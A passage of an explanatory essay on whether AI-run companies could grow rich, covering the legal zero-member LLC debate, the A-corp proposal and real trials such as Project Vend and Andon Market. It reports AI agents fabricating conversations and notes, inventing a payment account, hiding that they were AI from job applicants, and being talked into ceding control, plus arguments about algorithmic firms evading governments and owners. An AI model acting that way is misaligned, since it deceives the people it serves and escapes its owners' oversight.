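Polsia's customers have earned very little so far. Warner counted 8,791 companies on the platform. Cera said about 10 per cent had made at least a dollar, and the highest revenue he had seen was $3,000 or $4,000. He could not say whether any were profitable once their owners had paid for the AI and for their own time. About half of customers left in the first month and, when he last checked, about half of the rest left in the second, so about 25 of every 100 new customers would remain after two months.

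This is weak evidence about mature firms, because the businesses were only a few months old and many new businesses fail whoever runs them. Cera, who had founded companies before, started four himself in 2025, and three of them earned little or nothing. But the evidence does fit the accountancy example. If thousands of people rent the same AI to start similar businesses, few of those businesses will stand out.

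According to CzechCrunch, the payments company Stripe found that the number of one-person firms with annual revenue above $1 million had doubled in two years, and the number above $10 million had almost tripled. These figures measure revenue, not profit. They show that AI can replace a lot of staff, but not that it can replace the founder, because these firms still have a human owner who decides what to sell.

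Part of what these firms save on wages goes to the companies that supply the models. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* describes founders who are proud of this. Commenting on another founder's post, a start-up co-founder said that an AI bill of $113,000 was really a staffing budget spent differently. Larger organisations are less pleased. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to the bank UBS, about 60 per cent of organisations had real concerns about such costs, and that Uber had limited its spending.

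### Could the AI companies keep the money?

If the firms that use AI don't keep the savings, the companies that supply it might, depending on how hard they have to compete. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could, that is, if C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Railways are the usual example, because a second line beside the first is expensive to build and serves the same passengers.

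Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought that the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly, because training such a model is very expensive while using it to answer one more question is cheap. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies (markets with only a few sellers). A popular model may also collect more data from its users, improve, and so attract still more users.

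Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training is cheap compared with the market it opens up. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, compared with roughly $5 billion a year for answering users' questions and the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. They also argue that other companies can catch up at a fraction of the price. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that this sum leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib agree, but answer that anyone can now use that research to repeat the result for about $5 million.

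Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (fragments of words), and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Goldstein and Salib think user data matters much less than it once did, because companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check, and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Good practice problems are therefore worth more than a large number of users.

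Their argument is strongest where a slightly older model is good enough. An accountancy firm would probably be content with a model that was the world's best six months ago, and could get it cheaply or for nothing. But if two firms are competing to outwit each other, the one with the better AI manager may win every time, so both would pay a lot for the newest model. Patel's chief executive, whose single insight might be worth billions, is this kind of customer. The argument also concerns models that companies sell. The Omegas in Tegmark's story kept Prometheus to themselves and made their first fortune in much less time than a competitor would have needed to catch up.

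Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year, from about $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated roughly 6 per cent of it, and each has annual revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, about the same as an American grocery store's, so each makes a profit of $100 billion a year. Most of the benefit goes to everyone else, and wealth may even become more equal. Goldstein and Salib admit that other companies in the supply chain could take the surplus, such as those making chips or chip-making machines, whose markets are more concentrated than the market for models.

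Political influence would still be a concern. Even with margins as thin as a grocery store's, each company in the scenario would have $100 billion a year to spend, and Goldstein and Salib describe these companies as immensely powerful. If rivals can copy a model within six months, these companies would also have a strong motive to seek the entry controls that Stigler described.

So far, most of the new AI revenue has gone to companies that people manage, and the public figures vary in quality. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The newer figures do not come from the companies. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).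 Reuters cited one source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

Companies often annualise revenue by multiplying the latest month's figure by twelve, which can mislead if customers come and go. Polsia's revenue of $10 million a year was calculated this way, and half of its customers leave within a month. OpenAI and Anthropic may well keep their customers longer, but the method would still overstate their yearly revenue if the latest month was unusually good.

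High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* examines a claim by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, that each model earns more than it cost and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, larger model. Epoch AI notes that chief executives have a reason to sound optimistic. It tested the claim on GPT-5, using published reports and some educated guesses, and could give only a conditional answer even on whether the model had been profitable to run. If Altman and Amodei are right, their companies could build up great wealth once spending on new models slows. Until then, much of the money will go to suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity.

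### Leaving the money to grow

A firm with no lasting advantage over its rivals might still become rich by never spending anything. Yampolskiy's estimate that $1 million would become $1.6 trillion in 150 years implies a return of about 10 per cent a year, because 1.1 to the power of 150 is about 1.6 million. He states that the figure ignores inflation, but it also leaves out taxes, management costs and payouts, each of which would greatly reduce the total over 150 years.

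| Assumptions | What $1 million becomes after 150 years, in today's money |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent return, no inflation | $1.6 trillion |
| The same return with 3 per cent inflation | about $19 billion |
| As above, minus 2 percentage points a year for taxes and costs | about $1.2 billion |
| 10 per cent return, 3 per cent inflation, and 5 percentage points a year paid out | about $18 million |

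A firm that turned $1 million into $19 billion over 150 years would be rich, but dozens of people alive today have more. It would also have to avoid wars, confiscation, fraud and bad investments the whole time.

Full automation could change this arithmetic. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that fortunes have until now partly limited their own growth, because machines need workers. As the rich save and buy more machines, each extra machine earns less, while workers become more valuable and wages rise. If AI and robots could do all the work, new machines would no longer need workers, and returns could stay high however much the rich saved. Capital's share of income in developed countries, historically between 20 and 40 per cent, would then rise towards 100 per cent.

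In such an economy, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take well-judged risks and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving. Family fortunes have often ended because someone spent them. AI agents may be much easier than people to bind to a fixed policy, so an AI-run firm could keep saving for unusually long. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that AI that replaces labour will entrench whoever already has power. It counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money.

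Size helps too. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the fund. Piketty argues that this is because big funds can hire better managers and have more opportunities to invest.

All this is bad for equality, but it favours old fortunes over a new AI-run firm. If all capital earned 20 per cent a year, and the firm saved everything while everybody else spent a fifth of their returns, the firm's wealth would grow by 20 per cent a year and everybody else's by 16 per cent. A firm that started with a millionth of everybody else's combined wealth would need about 400 years to catch up. To catch up sooner, it would also need better investments, and Trammell and Patel expect the best ones to go to large investors who are already rich.

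Their prediction also depends on machines replacing nearly all human work, which has not happened. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They describe what would follow from full automation and make no claim about when it will arrive.

If it does arrive, they think a steep tax on large holdings of capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that countries would have to agree on it because investors can move their money abroad. They also consider a minimum spending rule. American foundations already have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but that would barely slow a fund earning several times as much, so the minimum would have to rise with returns. The rule would have to cover companies as well as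 people and foundations, or a company with no members could keep saving indefinitely.

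## A company with no human members

The owners of an ordinary company can stop it from hoarding money by voting themselves a dividend, replacing the managers or closing the business. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a company that has no owners and is controlled entirely by software. If the law allows such a company, it is the strongest support for the third link in the chain, retained wealth. Yampolskiy based his malevolent corporation on Bayern's proposal.

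### Money without a company

Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, began with Bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank or company runs. The computers on its network jointly record who has paid whom. Whoever holds the private key (a secret code) to some bitcoins can spend them, and the network doesn't check whether the holder is human. Trading software moved large sums before Bitcoin, but through accounts in the name of a person or firm. With Bitcoin, a program that ran a network of vending machines could collect the takings, pay someone to refill the machines and keep the rest, all without a bank account.

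The law treats a program as property, and property cannot own anything, so even if a program held the key to the bitcoins, a court might well decide that they belonged to whoever owned the program. A programmer who had kept a copy of the key could also spend them.

A program without a company could not do much with a fortune. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) imagines a program that locks people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. It could receive the ransom, but it couldn't rent a building, open a bank account or sue anyone who cheated it. It could pretend to be human, but that is fraud, and eventually somebody would expect to meet the person. A company avoids this problem because it can send a different representative to each meeting without surprising anyone.

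### Bayern's four steps

Bayern's method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of business whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. The members run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that they can write almost as they like. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
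2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as the software decides, within any limits the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that the software runs on and the rights to the software.
4. The founder leaves the company, which now has no members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and nobody inside it has the authority to overrule the software. The state can still regulate the company, sue it or ask a court to close it.

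Bayern repeats in *In the Company of Robots* (2021) that the software doesn't have to be clever. It could be a simple broker that buys and resells online storage. It does need a way to get a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses automatically. Bayern suggests that the founder hire a lawyer at the start and give them power only to defend the company in court.

### What happens when the last member leaves

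Lawyers disagree mainly about the fourth step. Many states base their law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York's statute also dissolves a company with no members, with some exceptions. Virginia, by contrast, lets a company form without members and sets no default deadline for finding a new one after the last has left.

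Bayern replies that the 90-day limit is only a default rule, which applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. The model statute lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and this one isn't on the list. The founder could therefore write into the agreement, before leaving, that the company will continue indefinitely without members.

He adds that dissolution only starts a period of winding up, which can last for years and during which the company can still sell assets and bring lawsuits. This is true, but it doesn't help a company grow rich, because the purpose of winding up is to pay the debts and hand out whatever remains.

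Matthew Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC, since New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute allows companies to survive for a period without members. If a company can exist for a time with no members, he argues, a judge cannot use the definition to decide how long that time may be.

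Bayern seems to have the stronger argument here, though his own case has a gap. Legislators allowed companies without members mainly so that lawyers could register them in advance and keep them ready for clients. Bayern accepts that these "shelf" companies are different from a business that software runs for decades. A judge who cared about the purpose of the law could allow shelf companies but refuse to allow the software-run business.

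Bayern thinks Scherer's real objection is that the result is too absurd for a court to accept. In response, Bayern imagines a robot's company buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it and sue. Bayern argues that returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unjust, and that it's hard to say what wrong the neighbours have suffered. He also notes that lawyers once thought a company with a single owner was a strange loophole, but such companies are now common.

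The story helps Bayern's argument because the robot has harmed nobody. If its company had cheated a thousand pensioners, many people would have a right to sue, and a judge would have a strong reason to look for a way to close the company. Bayern would want the court to punish the fraud and leave the company's structure alone, but a court might not separate the two.

### Owners without power

LoPucki also doubts that the model statute and New York's law permit a company with no members. But he accepts another version of Bayern's method, in which the founder sets up two companies with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the 90-day limit never applies. LoPucki thinks this would probably work in all or nearly all of the United States.

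Bayern had assumed that the trick would not work for a corporation, the form that most large American businesses take, because a corporation needs a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this in Delaware, where a corporation's founding document can replace the board with another arrangement. He filed a founding document for BA 230 Corporation stating that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead of a board, and the state accepted the filing. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires directors to be human, but this corporation has no directors. The experiment shows that an official will register such a company, which is weaker evidence than a judge upholding one after a dispute.

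Software could also control a company that has human members. Bayern imagines a founder who pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members of an LLC. Under the operating agreement, 990 of them must agree before anyone can change anything, and the founder pays 20 of them a little extra to vote no every time. The members therefore cannot interfere with the software. In a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands who have no power.

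There seems to be no public record of a company doing business this way. BA 230 Corporation was a test of the law, and in 2019 Bayern was still describing such companies as something courts would face later. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and a founder could falsely name someone as a member.

### Why LoPucki was alarmed

Bayern saw few disadvantages in letting people try this. Software can already do almost anything a company can do if one willing person or company cooperates with it, so he thought removing the person added little risk. LoPucki thinks removing the person adds a lot of risk, because that person might refuse to go along with something terrible.

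His first reason is that an algorithm would be more ruthless than a person. Even an unscrupulous business owner has limits, but an algorithm has no sympathy unless somebody programmed it in. This was a reasonable description of the software LoPucki had in mind in 2018, whose goals a programmer would set. Developers now train AI models to have scruples. Anthropic, for example, tries to make its model Claude honest and harmless. But this training is only one influence on a model's goals, and *How to Count AIs* points out that no human fully controls the result. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how ruthless an AI manager would be, and the answer may differ between models.

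LoPucki also thinks such a company would be harder to deter than one with a human in charge. A human owner can be imprisoned, may appall friends, relatives and colleagues, and risks being killed when planning a coup or a bombing. An algorithm would lose only the resources it spent on the attempt. LoPucki therefore expects these companies to do best in crime, where having no body to arrest gives them the greatest advantage over human competitors.

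An algorithm could also copy itself to run many companies. When LoPucki was writing, Delaware would register a company within an hour for $1,000, and Arizona charged $50 for slower registration. A human owner who wants ten companies in ten countries has to find ten trustworthy managers or run them all personally, and running them all personally gives a court grounds to treat them as one. An algorithm can run all ten at once. If ten countries each had a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies, LoPucki calculates that an algorithm with a company in every country would keep one of them on average.

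That figure is an average, and the chance that at least one company survives depends on whether the ten decisions are independent. If they are, the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If all ten parliaments are reacting to the same scandal and will probably vote the same way, it falls towards 10 per cent. Copying therefore protects the algorithm much better when governments act separately than when they cooperate.

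### Could governments close the gap?

Bayern originally wrote that legislatures could easily amend their statutes if they disliked his idea. LoPucki disagrees because governments compete to register companies. A founder can register a company in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place of registration still governs how the company runs itself. If California banned companies without human controllers, a founder could register one in another state and trade in California anyway.

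Registration also supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, and small states and countries that depend on such fees have a strong incentive to offer companies the lightest rules. LoPucki expects tax evaders, drug cartels and corrupt officials to oppose reform because they like anonymous companies, and privacy campaigners to oppose it for better reasons. Any companies already run by algorithms by then might spend money on the political debate themselves. Yampolskiy also thinks reform is unlikely, because so many jurisdictions would have to change their law. Bayern himself now says that stopping these companies would take "a fundamental overhaul of business law".

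Anonymity makes any ban harder to enforce. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. A founder would have had little difficulty hiding that no human was in control.

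LoPucki's prediction has held up only in part. In 2017 Congress was considering a bill that would have made American companies report who really owns them. LoPucki cited an estimate that the previous version had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress later passed a reporting law, but by March 2025, as *How to Count AIs* records, the US Treasury was exempting companies created in the United States, and only certain foreign companies still had to report. The American outcome is therefore close to what LoPucki expected. Europe fits his theory less well, because European Union countries had begun to require companies to disclose their owners before he wrote, although they too compete for registrations.

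An effective law against software-controlled companies would have to require a named human with real power to overrule the software, and give officials a way to check that this person exists. A law declaring that AI can never be a legal person would not affect Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and owns the software. A rule that every director must be human would not affect a company without directors. Requiring each company to have a human member would rule out the arrangement in which two companies own each other, but not the one with 1,000 powerless members.

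The law where a company is registered governs only its internal organisation, so any country where the company trades can still tax it, fine it or seize its property there. A country could also forbid its banks and land registries to deal with a company unless an identified person answers for it. LoPucki would reply that founders can hire people to pose as owners. But those people could talk to the police or try to take the money for themselves, so the algorithm would depend on human beings again.

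### A company designed for AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes deliberately bringing AI agents into company law. It starts from the difficulty of telling which AI did what. In its opening story, a householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in several AI systems from other suppliers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because somebody's agent has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

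The proposed solution, the A-corp, is a company run by AI and owned by identifiable people. The owners must disclose their names, and a sale of the company takes effect only once it is on a public record. Each A-corp has a secret digital key, and its acts are legally valid only if signed with that key. The AI manager can issue keys with narrower permissions to other agents, so that one may view the network settings while another may also spend up to $100. If an agent breaks the law, investigators can trace its signature through the chain of keys to the company and its owner. The company cannot avoid responsibility by claiming that the agent exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with the company's key as the company's own act.

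The A-corp is meant partly to ensure that there is always a human behind the company, whereas Bayern's founder leaves so that there is none. It also gives the law something to punish. An AI manager that needs money and computing power for its goals has a reason to avoid incurring damages, even if it cares nothing for the law, as long as the damages come out of funds it would otherwise use.

The owners would risk only what they had put into the company, as shareholders do now. An owner could therefore give an A-corp $1,000, let it take enormous risks, and leave the victims with almost nothing to claim. *How to Count AIs* answers that courts can already hold owners liable in some cases of abuse, and accepts that stricter rules may prove necessary. A larger difficulty is that people with something to hide would not choose to use an A-corp. The paper says that voluntary adoption will not be enough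 and that governments may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory. That requirement would face the competition for registrations that LoPucki describes, unless countries agreed to turn away AI agents without an A-corp.

### Who would leave the money behind?

Even if the law allows a company with no human members, a founder has to want to give up a profitable company. LoPucki lists reasons why somebody might do this, but most of them do not lead to a growing fortune. Terrorists would want the company to spend its money on attacks. A founder who hoped to profit while avoiding blame for the software's crimes would program it to pass on the profits instead of keeping them. Somebody acting out of curiosity might let the money accumulate, but would be unlikely to put in much.

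The strongest case is a donor who is about to die. Charities sometimes spend gifts on things the donor never wanted, and LoPucki thinks an algorithm might follow instructions more closely. The donor could leave $50 million to a company with no members and program its algorithm to promote his political views forever. He would not be alive to change his mind, and his heirs would have no vote. This company would keep its wealth, but it would start with only one man's fortune and still have to earn a good return on it.

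Most people who start a business want the profits, so they will stay on as owners. As Bayern explains in arguing that the founder has to leave, a founder who remains the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take whatever the company has earned. An AI manager in such a company may control millions of dollars from day to day, but only for as long as the owner agrees. The wealth belongs to the owner, and if the company uses it to influence a government, the owner can stop the spending or be held to account for it.

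This depends on the owner being able to dismiss the AI in practice as well as in law. The manager of an A-corp holds a key that lets it spend everything the company has. If it starts sending money abroad on Friday night and the owner reads the accounts on Monday, cancelling the key will not bring the money back. To keep control, an owner could require a second, human signature on large payments, but the company would then lose some of the speed for which people would hire an AI manager.

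## Real businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, a few companies have put AI agents in charge of small, real businesses, including an office fridge, a gift shop, a café and three online firms. The owner has stayed on in every case, so the trials provide no evidence about a company without members. They do test the first two links in the chain, autonomy and profit advantage.

### A fridge in an office

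Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial the company ran in 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests the safety of AI systems. For about a month, an AI agent nicknamed Claudius, based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

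People did all the physical work. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers and goods were real, but the staff also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its email tool could not send real emails.

The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused when employees tried to order harmful things. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and did not change the price when a customer pointed this out.

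The largest loss came from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others copied the request, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought many of them and sold them at a loss.

Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. If a shop buys a snack for $8 and prices it at $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

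On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs. After a real employee told it that no such person worked there, it threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This behaviour stopped after it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a fictitious meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained that somebody had made it believe it was human as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode.

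Notes like these would mislead the AI manager that relied on them, and also any court that used them as evidence.

### An AI boss for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) covers a longer and more successful phase. The company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a stock list that showed what each item cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and machines in New York and London.

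Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of this to a simple rule that made Claudius research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were now realistic. Anthropic compares the rule to the checklists that help human employees avoid mistakes their colleagues have already made.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions during the same period. By then, Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for discounts, which would have helped profits even if Claudius had not improved.

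Anthropic also put a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, over Claudius as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Claudius then gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. But when Claudius asked permission to treat customers leniently, Cash approved about eight times as many requests as it refused, and it refused over 100.

The fall in discounts also makes Cash look more successful than it was, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20 per cent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $10, so one extra refund can cancel out the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

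Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, which made it a poor supervisor. A third agent, Clothius, did better. It had its own tools and a job that did not overlap with Claudius's. It designed and sold T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, and even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

### Onions and an impostor

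In one test, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash was enthusiastic and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price had risen by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. At 80 cents a pound, for example, the shop would have owed $60.

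This is a bet on the price of onions, which an American law, the Onion Futures Act of 1958, bans. Neither agent noticed until another employee told them. Cash then cancelled the deal and apologised, so it seems not to have known about the law, or not to have thought of it. In a firm with no people, a customer, a competitor or a prosecutor would have had to point out the problem.

Similarly, when an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

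A failure more worrying for anyone who expects AI-run firms to hoard wealth began with a vote on the new chief executive's name. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that his whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius believed him without evidence. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. The people overseeing the trial had to take control back and give it to Cash.

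A company whose manager can be talked into accepting a new boss would not keep a fortune for long. A swindler could take control by telling the manager a plausible story, without hacking anything or forging a share certificate.

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try out a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), it went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Both groups of customers were unusual because they were trying to make the agent fail and had little to lose if they succeeded. Most ordinary shoppers would not try this, but a firm with millions in the bank would attract people who were more determined than these testers and who would keep what they got.

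### A gift shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and prints. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit.

Luna had far more freedom than Claudius. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras. Customers pick up a corded phone to talk to it, and it rings up their purchases on an iPad. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna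 asks the people it calls "the Board".

Luna found painters on Yelp, a review site for local businesses, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants by phone or video, but did not always tell them it was an AI. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that when one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

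Luna made careless mistakes early on. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule anyone to work, and the shop stayed closed for three days. It bought too many kinds of scented candle as well.

### Where did the money go?

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and predicted a profit within three months. The founders told the local television station KTVU that they thought a profit that soon was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

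The founders were right. After about five months, press reports put revenue at about $20,000, AI costs at about $20,000 and the remaining balance at around $60,000. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the revenue went back into the same account, Luna had $120,000 in all and had spent $60,000 of it. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI costs add up to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for all the stock, the furniture, the painters, the mural and the wages of two full-time workers.

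At an assumed $20 an hour, the wages alone would be about $35,000, so the balance cannot have covered everything. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer, so it probably pays them from its own funds, and it may well pay the AI bill or the rent separately. If it pays both the wages and the AI bill, the trial had spent around $95,000 more than it took in, although some of that money went into stock that has not yet been sold.

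The daily figures show how far the shop was from a profit.

| Item | Approximate amount per day |
|---|---|
| Rent | $250 |
| Two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour | $230 |
| AI costs | $130 |
| Total before paying for any stock | $610 |
| Revenue | $130 |

Luna's estimate of $500 a day looks too low, unless it left out some of these costs. If the shop pays half the retail price for its goods, it would need more than $1,200 a day in sales to break even, about nine times its actual sales.

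The shop's revenue did not even cover the rent, so replacing Luna with an unpaid human manager would not have saved it. The location, the high rent or the idea of the shop may have contributed to the failure, but Luna chose what to sell and is partly responsible. No human manager was given $100,000 to run a similar shop nearby, so we can't tell how much worse Luna did than a person would have.

Andon Labs may also have reasons to keep a losing shop open. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. If that is right, the losses are a fairly cheap way to get press coverage. The publicity also makes the sales figures harder to interpret, since some customers presumably came to see the AI rather than for the goods, and a tenth shop of this kind would not have that attraction.

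### The worker who was late for 17 shifts

In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time, though people were involved at nearly every stage. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

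Patel assumes that AI workers would properly consider everything in their files. Luna's policy was in its files, and each late arrival was a reason to check it, but Luna did not look until told to. The company could probably prevent a repeat by having ordinary software compare the timesheets with the policy every week, but that works only for rules that people already know the agent is likely to forget.

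Andon Labs gives Luna's workers guaranteed pay and full legal protection, Fortune (2026) reported. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. Davis fears that an algorithmic corporation would pay its workers as little as possible, but Luna had no opportunity to do so. Its patience with these workers therefore doesn't show that AI managers will be kind employers.

### A café in Stockholm

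Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

The ordering went less well. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays examples from Andon Labs. Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began to display Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

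Each of these mistaken orders makes some sense on paper, since cafés serve eggs and canned tomatoes keep longer, but anyone standing in the kitchen would have seen the problem. Mona depended on the staff to tell it what they could see, and they did so only after the eggs had arrived. More cameras or a better equipment list might help, but somebody has to know that the missing stove matters before writing it down.

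In November 2026 the café was reportedly still making few sales, and its AI bill often matched the day's revenue. On those days, no revenue was left for beans, wages or rent.

The share of revenue spent on AI could fall quickly. If Mona's whole bill fell as steeply as OpenAI's price for reading text did between o3 and GPT-5, and its workload stayed the same, AI would cost 12.5 per cent of revenue. More customers would also lower the share, because much of the work, such as planning the week's shifts, takes about as much text for 100 customers as for 20. But a human-run café could buy the same cheap AI for ordering and leave the decision about eggs to its kitchen staff.

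### Three online businesses

An online business has no premises to equip or staff, so it should suit an AI manager much better than a physical one. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, set out to test this by buying small firms. Two of its founders previously started Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026, Skyfall said it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months.

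By November Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and handed them to Steve-001, a group of AI agents with different jobs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7 per cent, another's is still 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third business is too new to judge.

All these figures come from Skyfall, which was also announcing a $2 million programme to buy five more start-ups. They measure revenue, which a firm can raise by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. The percentage also doesn't show how big the business is. Growth of 127.7 per cent is far easier for a firm making $1,000 a month, which would reach $2,277, than for one making $100,000, which would have to reach $227,700.

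Some of the first firm's growth may also have come before Steve took charge. In its own announcement, Skyfall AI measures that growth over the last quarter but says Steve had been running the firm for "over two months".

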